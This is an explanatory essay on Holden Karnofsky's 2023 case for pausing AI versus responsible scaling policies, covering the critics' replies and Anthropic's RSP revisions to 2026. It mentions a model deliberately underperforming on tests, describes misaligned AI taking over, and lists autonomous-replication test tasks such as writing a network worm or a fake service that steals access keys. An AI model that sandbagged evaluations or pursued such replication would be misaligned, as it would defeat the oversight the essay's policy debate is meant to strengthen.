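# Holden Karnofsky's "We're Not Ready": responsible scaling policies versus pausing AI

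## What Karnofsky argued in October 2023

*We're Not Ready* (2023) is an essay by Holden Karnofsky on whether the world should stop building more capable AI systems, and what to ask of AI companies if it doesn't. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk and other causes, and helped run it until July 2023, according to Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. He wrote that he would pause AI development worldwide if the decision were his, but he was spending much of his time on the more modest goal of getting companies to adopt responsible scaling policies. Under these policies, a company stops only if its models become more dangerous than its safeguards can handle. He disclosed that his spouse was the President of Anthropic, one of those companies, and that through the marriage he had a financial interest in both Anthropic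 and OpenAI.

### The open letter and the first responsible scaling policies

The demand for a pause had reached a wide public seven months earlier with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. They wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed early, and the number of signatures later passed 31,000. Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify compliance.

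This was a call for an unconditional pause, one that would start immediately regardless of what current models can be shown to do. A conditional pause starts only when a stated condition holds, and ends when stated safeguards are in place. A company can commit to a conditional pause in advance through a responsible scaling policy (RSP). ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and has since renamed itself METR, developed the idea during 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a developer's published account of what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protective measures, and of the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up until those measures improve. METR credited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, with much of the content and design, and Karnofsky and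 Chris Painter with help on framing and language.

In METR's view, a good RSP covers five things. The developer states which test results would indicate that further scaling is unsafe, which protections it relies on, and how it will catch warning signs early. It says whether it is prepared to pause if capabilities pass the safe limit before protections catch up. Finally, it explains both how outsiders can check that it keeps its word and how it will avoid changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way. METR thought the protections needed for some capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, were so far off that a developer might have to commit to an indefinite pause.

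In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) later gave the promise underlying responsible scaling policies a more general name, the "if-then commitment". Once a model can do X, the developer must have protection Y ready, and must delay development or deployment if Y is not ready. A company can adopt such a commitment voluntarily, and a regulator could enforce one.

METR recognized from the start that such promises could let careless developers get ahead while careful ones slowed down. It therefore suggested that developers include an escape clause. Under this clause, a company might in some scenarios continue scaling if it believed its rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the clause and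 that its own scaling was no longer safe.

### How the ASL-3 rule worked

Anthropic's first RSP took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its own account. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2, meaning that the model showed some early signs of dangerous knowledge but wasn't reliable enough to add much to what a search engine offers. The company thought the next generation of models might reach ASL-3.

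Anthropic classed a model as ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe above the level that search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it showed early signs of replicating without human help. Anthropic's examples of catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it planned to test for help with bioweapons first. To test for replication, it proposed tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, such as building a fake copy of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys, or writing a worm that spreads across a network of undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold for ASL-3 if it passed half the tasks.

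Anthropic counted a model's abilities even if they emerged only after further tuning, provided the tuning cost less than 1% as much as the original training. That budget is almost certainly enough to remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests, so Anthropic was classifying models by what a thief could make them do.

Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure the weights (the model's numerical parameters) so well that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. It also had to restrict knowledge of its training techniques to those who needed it, and to define ASL-4 and the tests for it. Before Anthropic deployed the model, even internally, world-class experts had to try and fail to get it to help them cause a catastrophe. Anthropic would also use automated systems to monitor for misuse, and would log its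 own internal use for at least 30 days.

Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which real danger began. A model just under the trigger at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be at only about two-thirds of the dangerous level.

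If a test triggered and the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the model was really close to ASL-3. If the test was too cautious, the company could write a better one, amend the policy and resume. If the model was close, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place. If the model had already passed the ASL-3 threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and senior executives would decide whether the danger was serious enough to delete them.

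The general commitment behind these steps was to pause scaling, or delay new releases, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, singled this out as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy, and described the company as adopting its protocols unilaterally. Taken at its word, then, Anthropic was promising a unilateral pause if it came to that: a halt by one company while its competitors continue. It also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford one. There was an exit, though a narrow one. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could envisage loosening the restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments. The board could also amend the policy after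 consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to be independent of shareholders. (Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause.)

Responsible scaling policies depend on tests for dangerous capabilities. The ideal experiment, as Karnofsky described it, would give novices basic equipment and an AI model, ask them to make and release a particular weapon, and compare them with a group who had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly relied on much easier tests, such as questions about biology. These can show that a model is still far from dangerous, but they are much less informative once the model starts to do well. METR admitted that nobody could yet be sure of building tests that catch the warning signs without constant false alarms.

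### Why he would pause

Karnofsky's starting point in *We're Not Ready* was that he was generally optimistic about technology, except for AI and the biology relevant to advanced bioweapons. He estimated a 10–90% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims diverge from what people want, would end up running the world if developers built sufficiently advanced systems relatively soon and on something like the current path. He summarized this wide range as "above 10%". He also saw a better than 10% chance of transformative AI within a few years, meaning AI that changes the world roughly as much as the industrial revolution did.

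Multiplying the lowest values of the two figures gives about a 1% chance that misaligned AI takes over as a result of developments in the next few years. Karnofsky did not do this multiplication, and he probably thought the true figure was higher. But it shows that his conclusion requires little certainty, since someone who thinks disaster is unlikely, and unlikely to come soon, can still find the risk intolerable.

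Karnofsky argued that the world was not ready because protective measures would take a long time to develop. Information security strong enough to prevent theft of the most dangerous models could take years to build. Alignment, the science of getting AI systems to do what people intend, needed breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. He thought even decades of hard work might not be enough, so if transformative AI arrived within a few years, there was no realistic chance of being adequately protected in time.

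Karnofsky had not favoured a pause a few years earlier. He changed his view because existing models had become good enough that researchers could learn a great deal about alignment by studying them, which weakened the case for building bigger ones to study. He also could no longer rule out that a modest increase in scale would produce a catastrophically dangerous model, or that someone would create one by improving a finished model with new tools, better fine-tuning or cleverer prompting. Anyone holding stolen weights could use every later improvement of this kind, so a model that is harmless when it leaks may not stay harmless. Training even slightly larger models therefore seemed to him to add to the risk. Anthropic's 1% tuning allowance was an attempt to account for improvements to finished models, but it covered only the techniques known at the time of testing.

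Karnofsky would choose a far broader pause than the one in the open letter. It would be global, backed by regulation, and would cover investment as well as research. It would stop general improvements in AI capability beyond the state of the art, along with any algorithmic advance that could contribute significantly to them. It would also stop the manufacture of the hardware most useful for large training runs, such as Nvidia's H100 chips. Work on narrow applications, or on making models harder to misuse, could continue, though he conceded that no policy could draw that line perfectly. The letter's signatories had asked for six months without larger training runs and had said explicitly that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general.

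Karnofsky's pause would end once it was clear how to advance AI somewhat further at negligible risk of catastrophe, and it would start again before developers went beyond that point. The second pause might follow almost immediately. He found it plausible that the right course was decades or more of pausing, or of small advances with pauses between them. Knowing when to pause again would require a scientific understanding of AI strong enough to guarantee early warning of any dangerous capability the world could not yet handle.

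After the first halt, this approach works much like an RSP, in that developers advance a little, test, and stop if protections are lacking. But everyone would have to obey, only negligible risk would be acceptable, and development would begin from a standstill. Karnofsky described this as what would happen if everyone shared his views, which he did not expect.

### Partial pauses

What worried him was the kind of pause that campaigning might actually produce. He called the likely results partial pauses, and described four:

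- Some countries impose a pause and others do not. Many researchers move, and the scaling continues elsewhere.
- Governments ban large training runs for a time but leave chip production, algorithms and improvements to finished models alone. Those keep advancing during the ban. When it fails or ends, perhaps because someone finds a method it does not cover, or offers safeguards that look better than they are, or because the public decides that the advocates cried wolf, developers can use everything that has accumulated. Progress then comes much faster than it would have without a ban, with a more intense international race.
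- Lawmakers pass rules so badly designed or so full of loopholes that compliance is a matter of honour. People who worry about the risks leave AI development altogether, people who worry less race ahead, and protective measures fall further behind capabilities.
- The campaign yields no regulation, or regulation aimed at the wrong thing, such as limits on deploying language models but not on training them. The worried people withdraw all the same.

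The problem in the last two cases is who continues developing AI. METR had tried to address the same problem with its escape clause. It also counts against RSPs, since a voluntary policy is an honour system by design and only the more cautious companies are likely to take it seriously.

Karnofsky said it was much harder to tell whether partial pauses would be good or bad, and he judged two cases. In the first, the US Congress passes a moratorium on training runs above a compute threshold set at about the level of the best existing models. The implicit intention is to keep it until there is a convincing scientific way to bound the risks, and the public supports it broadly, if not overwhelmingly. He thought this would probably be good, even if enforcement at home was weak, there was no sign yet of enforcement abroad, and nothing was done about hardware, algorithms or improvements to finished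 models. Such a law would send other countries a strong signal that the threat was serious, and he hoped enforcement and protective measures would follow.

In the second case, a president imposes the pause by executive order. The next administration of the other party would probably overturn it, enforcement is spotty, and the order again doesn't restrict hardware or algorithms. Karnofsky guessed that this would be bad. He had "very low confidence" in his view of the moratorium.

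The two cases share most of their faults. Both would leave chips and algorithms alone, and neither comes with firm enforcement. The moratorium does poorly by the standards of Karnofsky's own list, since it covers only one input to AI progress in one country. It differs from the executive order in that a legislature passed it with public support, so it might last and grow stricter. His doubts about asking for a pause were therefore mostly political doubts about whether enough people would want one for long enough. That objection is more limited than his list of four dangers suggests, and evidence about public opinion could change it.

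Karnofsky had not decided whether he should advocate any particular policy, but he thought at least someone should campaign for a pause, partly because the attempt would show how far the public could be mobilised. He did not want to stand in the way of such a campaign, or for anyone to mistake his silence for opposition if more people agreed with him than it seemed.

### The case for responsible scaling policies

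Karnofsky doubted that a big coalition would form around the pause he wanted, because too many people disagreed with him about the risk. Some thought the dangers were far off or ridiculous. Others thought they might be real and near but expected security and alignment work to keep up, helped by access to more advanced models. A third group accepted that the risks were real and near but thought they might be small, and cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries.

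Karnofsky argued that all of these groups should be able to support RSPs. As he explained in 2024, people in the first group think a dangerous capability will never arrive, so they can expect the commitment to require little more than the tests. People in the second group expect the safeguards to be ready, so they too should expect few pauses. The third group is harder to persuade. A pause by American companies gives up some of the lead that these people want to protect, so they will see little downside in a promise to pause only if they think the conditions for a pause will not arise or if the promise includes a way out.

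Karnofsky hoped people with very different views would agree that some conditions would justify a pause. He expected this agreement to make well-designed and well-enforced regulation easier to get. People could accept certain conditions without accepting that these were the only ones. He thought the conditions could tighten later, and that the most valuable step was to agree that the world must prepare for a pause at all.

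He also thought that good regulation would be very hard to design, and that even his own ideal pause would be hugely challenging to work out in detail. For problems like this, he preferred that someone try to solve part of the problem first, then find the faults and revise. Companies could start on RSPs at once, while regulation might take a very long time. METR had the same sequence in mind. Several developers would adopt policies within months, outsiders would compare and criticise them, and regulators would later draw on the tested practices and the people who had run them.

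Karnofsky acknowledged the danger that governments would treat RSPs as enough, and either decline to regulate or simply copy the companies' policies into law. He said explicitly that RSPs alone could not contain the risks, and that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves. METR wrote much the same in a paragraph it revised that October, after readers worried that it was offering RSPs as a good substitute for regulation.

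Karnofsky thought the risk was worth taking. He argued that if there is strong support for going beyond what companies want, politicians will treat the industry's own rules as a minimum. If there isn't, industry standards that include conditional pauses are much better than none. This argument works if RSPs don't affect which of these situations comes about, but a policy that reassures legislators could weaken support for stricter law. His main answer was that supporters of RSPs should be open, as he was trying to be, about how far the policies fell short. He added that fighting an improvement because people might mistake it for a solution felt "icky" to him, though he found it hard to say why. His critics answered that they were not defending the status quo and wanted to ask for something else.

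## The case for asking for a pause outright, and the replies

Most of the case against responsible scaling policies (RSPs) was already public when Karnofsky published his essay on 27 October 2023. The critics took the danger at least as seriously as he did but thought he was asking for the wrong thing. Several of them argued with him in the comments under the essay, and he later answered some of them. Two supporters of RSPs, Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, had published their own defences earlier that month, which include some of the best replies to the critics.

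### Candour

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy, who headed the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed as Gabe wrote that they kept meeting people working on AI safety who would love progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people) to stop, but thought it wouldn't. These people promoted something feasible instead, and kept quiet about wanting a stop in case they lost credibility. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, because hiding a belief in this way predictably leaves other people believing something false.

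Leahy and Gabe said other people's silence was doing them practical harm. When they asked for a halt, people told them that they were a minority and that most of the safety community, especially around Open Philanthropy, disagreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used his company's RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and METR had called RSPs a "pragmatic middle ground". Each person who kept quiet made it harder for the next one to speak. Leahy and Gabe wanted Open Philanthropy and METR to put out a press release saying that in a sane world all AGI progress would stop, and that if it didn't, there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die.

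Karnofsky's essay, published three days later, came close to the statement they had asked for. Christiano, whose silence they had singled out, published his views on the same day they did. He wrote that a global, long-lasting and well-enforced pause that covered some kinds of computing hardware would reduce the risk significantly further, but that the world was not united behind one. By the end of the month, the charge of concealment no longer applied to either man.

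The complaint about emphasis is harder to dismiss. A legislator who hears about RSPs from a company is unlikely to find the forum post in which Karnofsky, who supports them, says he would rather pause. He was also speaking for himself, not for Open Philanthropy. Greg Colbourn commented under *We're Not Ready* that someone with so much influence over grants should be much more vocal, and wondered how much Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic explained his preference for RSPs.

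The best reply to Leahy and Gabe came from a reader who compared RSPs to the minimum wage. Someone who wants $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and this is only dishonest if they deny wanting $20. Another reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy and the AI companies did believe that progress should stop. If they didn't, Leahy and Gabe were mistaking disagreement for cowardice. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, one of the two was disappointed with people who had answered that omissions aren't lies. OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, agreed that half-stated beliefs make honesty harder for others, but thought the talk of lying and cowardice was misplaced. She had once largely shared Leahy and Gabe's view, but had grown more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington.

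### False assurance

Siméon Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, compared RSPs with how other dangerous industries manage risk. Campos worked on AI standards and had spent some months studying nuclear safety. In standard risk management, an operator first states how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. It then searches systematically for ways the harm could happen, estimates the risk of each, and changes the design until the risk falls below the limit. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor designs to limit core damage to a theoretical rate of once in 10,000 years.

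Anthropic and METR had skipped the first step and started with tests of what models can do. Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world on its own. Campos replied that it matters a lot whether this means one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and he doubted that Anthropic could demonstrate the latter. METR's example of a dangerous capability was making most people with a life sciences degree about as good at developing bioweapons as specialists with PhDs. Without a stated limit on risk, nobody could say why "most" was the right share, or whether a tenth of them would be acceptable.

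Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause extinction. Several put it above 1%, and the highest answer was 5%. The poll was informal, and he didn't report how many people he asked or how they reached their figures, so it is weak evidence about ASL-3 models. But he wanted companies to commission this kind of estimate from an independent panel and publish it. At odds like these, he thought "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name than "responsible scaling", and he proposed calling the policies "voluntary safety commitments" instead.

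Campos worried more about legislation. Policymakers would struggle to tell an ambitious RSP from a weak one, because the difference lies in details that nobody has quantified. Companies would push for the weak version, which is also easier to accept because it implies that capability and safety don't conflict. Supporters promised to tighten the policies over time. Campos knew of industries where that had happened, such as aviation, but it had taken decades and a series of crashes.

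The tests could also mislead. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay argued that companies have more reason to pass a test than to make a system safe, so a test that misses the dangerous behaviour makes the system look safer than it is. Hubinger (2023) wrote in *RSPs are pauses done right* that careful engineers can test capabilities reliably. The AI researcher David Krueger replied that new methods of getting more out of a finished model appear often and unpredictably, and that a model may do much more as part of a larger system than it could alone.

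Hubinger conceded that he had probably put it too strongly, but he still thought the problem was manageable. He argued that such methods had so far added little compared with scaling, that developers could test for the abilities that would make those methods more powerful, and that a company could keep its largest model mostly in-house. The first point was about the models of 2023, and later methods might add more.

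The critics largely won the argument over the name "responsible scaling policies". Karnofsky leaned towards changing it, though he didn't feel strongly. Christiano thought it was reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction was not being "responsible".

The critics got less satisfactory answers about the law. Karnofsky told Campos that individual companies tend to revise their policies faster than whole industries revise their standards. Hubinger, replying under Campos's essay, agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient and said this was not their disagreement. They differed on whether enacting weak rules would make it easier or harder to get better ones. Campos thought there would be too little time for revisions, while Hubinger expected repeated opportunities to legislate as AI's economic impact grew. Neither could show much evidence for his forecast at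 the time.

Karnofsky tried again to explain why he disliked opposing an improvement because others might find it sufficient. He granted that an improvement could do net harm for that reason, but thought people should accept it, say openly that it was insufficient, and trust themselves to win that argument. If everyone held out for something better, he argued, coalitions would be very hard to build, because people can agree that a proposal beats the status quo much more easily than that it beats the best alternative. This is a sensible general rule for politics, but it doesn't rule out that RSPs were one of the harmful exceptions he allowed for.

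### The burden of proof

Akash Wasil, another critic, objected that RSPs let a company keep scaling until somebody finds that its model is dangerous. He wanted developers to show that scaling was safe before they scaled, and thought governments might be willing to start with that stricter rule.

Karnofsky asked how much proof Wasil had in mind. He said nobody knew how to rule out, for instance, that later improvements would make a stolen model catastrophically dangerous, so demanding that much proof would amount to an immediate pause. If Wasil would accept less, his demand might be compatible with RSPs. Another commenter argued that a good RSP already puts the burden of proof on the company, which must test its model and argue from the results that the next step is safe. This commenter put the overall risk below 1% as long as Anthropic could truthfully say that its tests showed a model was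 well short of ASL-3. The argument would fail if capabilities jumped between tests, or if a model learned to underperform on purpose.

Karnofsky's answer is good but incomplete. "Prove it is safe" covers a range of demands, and the strictest of them amounts to a pause. But he did not address who judges the proof. A commenter posting as aaguirre, who defended the Future of Life Institute's letter under Hubinger's essay, thought this was crucial, because the competitive pressure that drives scaling also pushes a company not to pause, or to resume early if it does. The commenter wanted developers to satisfy an outside body before proceeding, with no presumption that a pause would be temporary, since there might be no way to make the next generation of systems safe.

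### A compromise with whom?

Karnofsky called RSPs "a robustly good compromise" with people whose views differed from his. One commenter objected to compromising at all, arguing that you don't negotiate with someone who wants to kill you over how many limbs they may take, and that Amodei himself put the chance of a catastrophe from this technology at 10–25%. Karnofsky replied that compromise counted in a proposal's favour, other things being equal, because it could win more people's support, but he did not claim that this settled the matter.

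Campos made the narrower objection that RSPs could hardly be a robust compromise with people who disagreed with Karnofsky, because people more worried than he was had pushed back strongly. When another reader suggested that Karnofsky meant only people less worried than himself, a follow-up comment parodied the claim by suggesting that a global limit on computing power would also be a compromise with everyone, if one counted only the pessimists.

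Karnofsky confirmed that he had meant compromising with people who were less worried and wanted less caution. Given how things stood, he thought this was the most likely way to make progress. His reasoning makes sense for voluntary policies, since a company can adopt one without the consent of people who want a pause, and nobody can force it to adopt one. It is less convincing for regulation, where Karnofsky was counting on a broad coalition but had left the people most willing to campaign for strict rules out of the compromise.

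### Whether the conditions were real

The sharpest exchange was over whether Anthropic had promised anything that might force it to stop. Wasil wrote that its RSP didn't make clear what would trigger a pause, how long it would last, or which safeguards would allow the company to resume. Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft the policy, called this "patently false". He cited the policy's general commitment to pause, its ASL-3 threshold, and the security and deployment rules attached to that threshold.

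Oliver Habryka, who took Wasil's side, did not dispute that the document contained these things, but he said the deployment rules had no bearing on when Anthropic would stop training larger models. He described the security measures as a checklist that the company could complete whenever it chose. Completing it would cost money, but he could not imagine it preventing Anthropic from scaling when it wanted to. He compared the commitment to OpenAI's promise to spend a share of its computing power on alignment research, which he said nobody would call a commitment to pause.

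Hubinger answered that Anthropic would still have to wait if a model reached the threshold before the security was ready. He accepted that this was a relatively weak commitment to pause, that the RSP did not yet detail any conditions for stopping training apart from security, and that a lot depended on how Anthropic would define ASL-4. Habryka thought it "only barely denotatively true" that Anthropic had committed to a pause, and suggested they end the discussion there. A participant opened a prediction market on whether the security rules would lead to a pause of at least a month, and for a time the probability stood at 35%.

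Hubinger was right about the text, because a delay while engineers finish known work is a conditional pause by the ordinary definition. But the critics cared about a different case, in which nobody knows how to make the next model safe and the company has to stop. Anthropic had left that case to the standards for ASL-4, which it had yet to write. Another commenter summarized the policy as Anthropic planning ahead a bit, taking the precautions it thought sensible, and pausing when it thought that was a good idea. Anthropic had not promised, for example, to let an outside board approve its later tests, though it could have.

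Amodei had described the policy similarly in an interview, which Adam Scholl quoted in a comment on Hubinger's essay, saying that it "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Hubinger's main answer to the worry about ASL-4 was that Anthropic had promised to define the level before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic had not yet written that definition, so only its later conduct could show whether the critics were right.

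### What Hubinger and Christiano expected to follow

Hubinger did not think the gap was an oversight. He thought developers could already test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, but that nobody yet knew how to test reliably whether it would try. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, he wanted companies to leave an explicit gap in their policies for the second kind of test, because he thought any version they wrote in 2023 would be too easy to game.

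He hoped that companies would promise to stop at given capabilities and that governments would turn those promises into law. By the time models might be able to seize control, researchers would have worked out how to check whether a developer really understands its model. The law would then require developers to pass that check, and those who failed would stay blocked and have to move their resources from scaling to research on how models work.

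Hubinger gave several reasons for starting with companies. People will give up possible future gains more readily than gains they already have, so it is easier to get a commitment that takes effect later. Early successes bring more influence, as they do for American presidents dealing with Congress. Once most companies have accepted a standard, governments find it natural to impose it on the rest. He also argued that advocates of a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could campaign to have it written into RSPs. Those who wanted a permanent stop could ask for impossible conditions.

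Colbourn found the complaint that a pause was too vague "quite enraging", arguing that companies could simply stop building bigger models and leave the details of restarting until later. Other commenters thought development should resume only when scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build AGI safely, a condition nobody could yet turn into a benchmark. One suggested that, in the meantime, a company could promise not to pass a given point until named outside researchers had approved a test of understanding. That promise would have bound Anthropic without requiring anyone to design the test in 2023.

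Christiano's defence rested more openly on regulation. Like METR, he expected regulators to draw on practices that companies had already tried, and he thought RSPs would make serious precautions seem legitimate. He said he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder. He admitted that he was not a policy expert and was relying partly on his impression that people with more expertise broadly agreed.

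He acknowledged that voluntary policies were unlikely to be universal or to have adequate oversight, and said that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He thought a very good RSP might cut the risk about tenfold, but that a pessimist could reasonably think a more than 10% chance of global catastrophe would remain even if every developer had one. He called the tests in Anthropic's policy extremely rough, wanted outside audits of the company's security, and would have preferred independent oversight to having Anthropic's own board approve changes to the policy.

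### Pausing now or later

A separate argument for conditional pauses concerned timing. During an online debate week on pausing AI in September 2023, one contributor compared a conditional pause with a temporary ban on any model more powerful than GPT-4. Like Karnofsky, the contributor worried that chips and algorithms would build up during such a ban and that progress would surge after it. Regulators would also have to keep lowering the limit, because the computing power needed to build an equally dangerous model would fall by about two-thirds each year.

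A conditional pause would start later, when safety researchers would have better models to study and the evidence of danger would be clearer, so the contributor expected governments to accept a longer pause. A conditional pause would also be easier to obtain, because nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. The contributor accepted that progress would speed up after a conditional pause too, though less. A worldwide permanent halt might be the best outcome, but the contributor set it aside as unrealistic.

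In reply to *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, another essay from that debate, people who wanted a pause said they meant a stopgap until international rules were in place, not a temporary halt followed by business as usual. They argued that such a pause need not end with the sudden use of chips and algorithms that had built up in the meantime. Another commenter pointed out that if this build-up counts against a pause, it also counts against the pauses in RSPs.

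The argument also depends on what the pause covers. It counts against a ban on large training runs alone, which the open letter had asked for, but it is much weaker against the pauses Karnofsky and Christiano would have chosen in an ideal world, which would also have restricted hardware. It is still unclear whether such a pause is politically possible. In a comment on *We're Not Ready*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller cited recent surveys as a sign that a strongly enforced global pause would have a lot of public support. He added that public stigma could slow the industry even without legislation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that people might support a pause on scaling. But he didn't expect them to support halting hardware production for more than ten years, which he thought would probably dismantle companies like Nvidia and cause huge job losses and a large fall in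 the stock market. He acknowledged that he might be overestimating how much hardware production would have to stop.

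## Do voluntary commitments to pause hold?

Anthropic's general commitment to pause lasted 29 months. The company removed it on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its RSP. Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of such policies, led the revision. The removal is the main test so far of the critics' 2023 prediction that Anthropic's conditions would never stop it from scaling when it wanted to.

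### From version 1.0 to version 2.2

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 of Anthropic's policy retained the commitment to pause but loosened many of the rules around it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) logs these changes. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed 1% tuning allowance and the sixfold safety buffer, because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It also began testing every six months instead of every three. A model that could replicate without human help would now prompt more tests rather than stricter safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

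At the same time, Anthropic disclosed some small lapses under the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that none of this had made its models much less safe, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance.

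Hubinger's main answer to worries about ASL-4 was that Anthropic had promised to define that level before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't come grouped in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It activated its ASL-3 protections that May, but in February 2026 it still described its higher levels as "largely undefined". It never set out in detail the standards most likely to force a long halt.

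The other change came on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not much affect the risks ASL-3 was meant to address. That may be correct, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement in the same month it had to meet it, and Karnofsky later wrote that protecting against such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available.

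### What replaced the commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations still have an if-then form. Once a model reaches a given capability, its developer should make a strong argument that the model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Ideally, third parties with authority over all the leading developers would judge these arguments. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

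Anthropic's own plans are less demanding. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. It has met some of these goals. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it completed a goal on testing its safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. This is encouraging, though Anthropic chose goals it thought it could achieve.

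Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then decide whether to proceed. If their case depends heavily on the risks that other companies would create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. One reader pointed out that the company had not required its chief executive to act on the report's conclusion about benefits and risks.

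An appendix retains a limited conditional pause, only for models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it loses its lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

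Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these situations apply. The situations also don't cover the case that worried people most in 2023, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is moving ahead without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and did not restore the commitment. In version 3.1 it clarified that it could still pause in other circumstances, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so. In version 3.2 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.3 it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4 it stopped promising fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead guaranteed them to at least 200 employees.

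It also redefined the threshold for automated AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at both twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. For this second test, automation must be a plausible cause, and further acceleration must seem likely. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

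### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its RSP about a year after the company adopted it. He joined full-time in January 2025 and was pushing to revise the policy by February. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post published on the day of the revision, he took significant responsibility for it and said he was excited about the result. He mainly wanted to correct what he saw as design flaws. He did not think the catastrophic risk from current models was high, and he had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely.

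Karnofsky's first reason was that Anthropic could not build some of the required safeguards in time. People generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers at the next thresholds. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that it would have a similar effect. He didn't think Anthropic should do that alone.

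Anthropic supported this point by citing the research organisation RAND, which had called its own highest security standard "currently not possible". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic's new recommendations call for roughly the next standard down, even for automated AI research. But Habryka, one of the 2023 critics, agreed that the goal was out of reach. He said he had repeatedly told Anthropic staff this, and that almost all of them had dismissed him.

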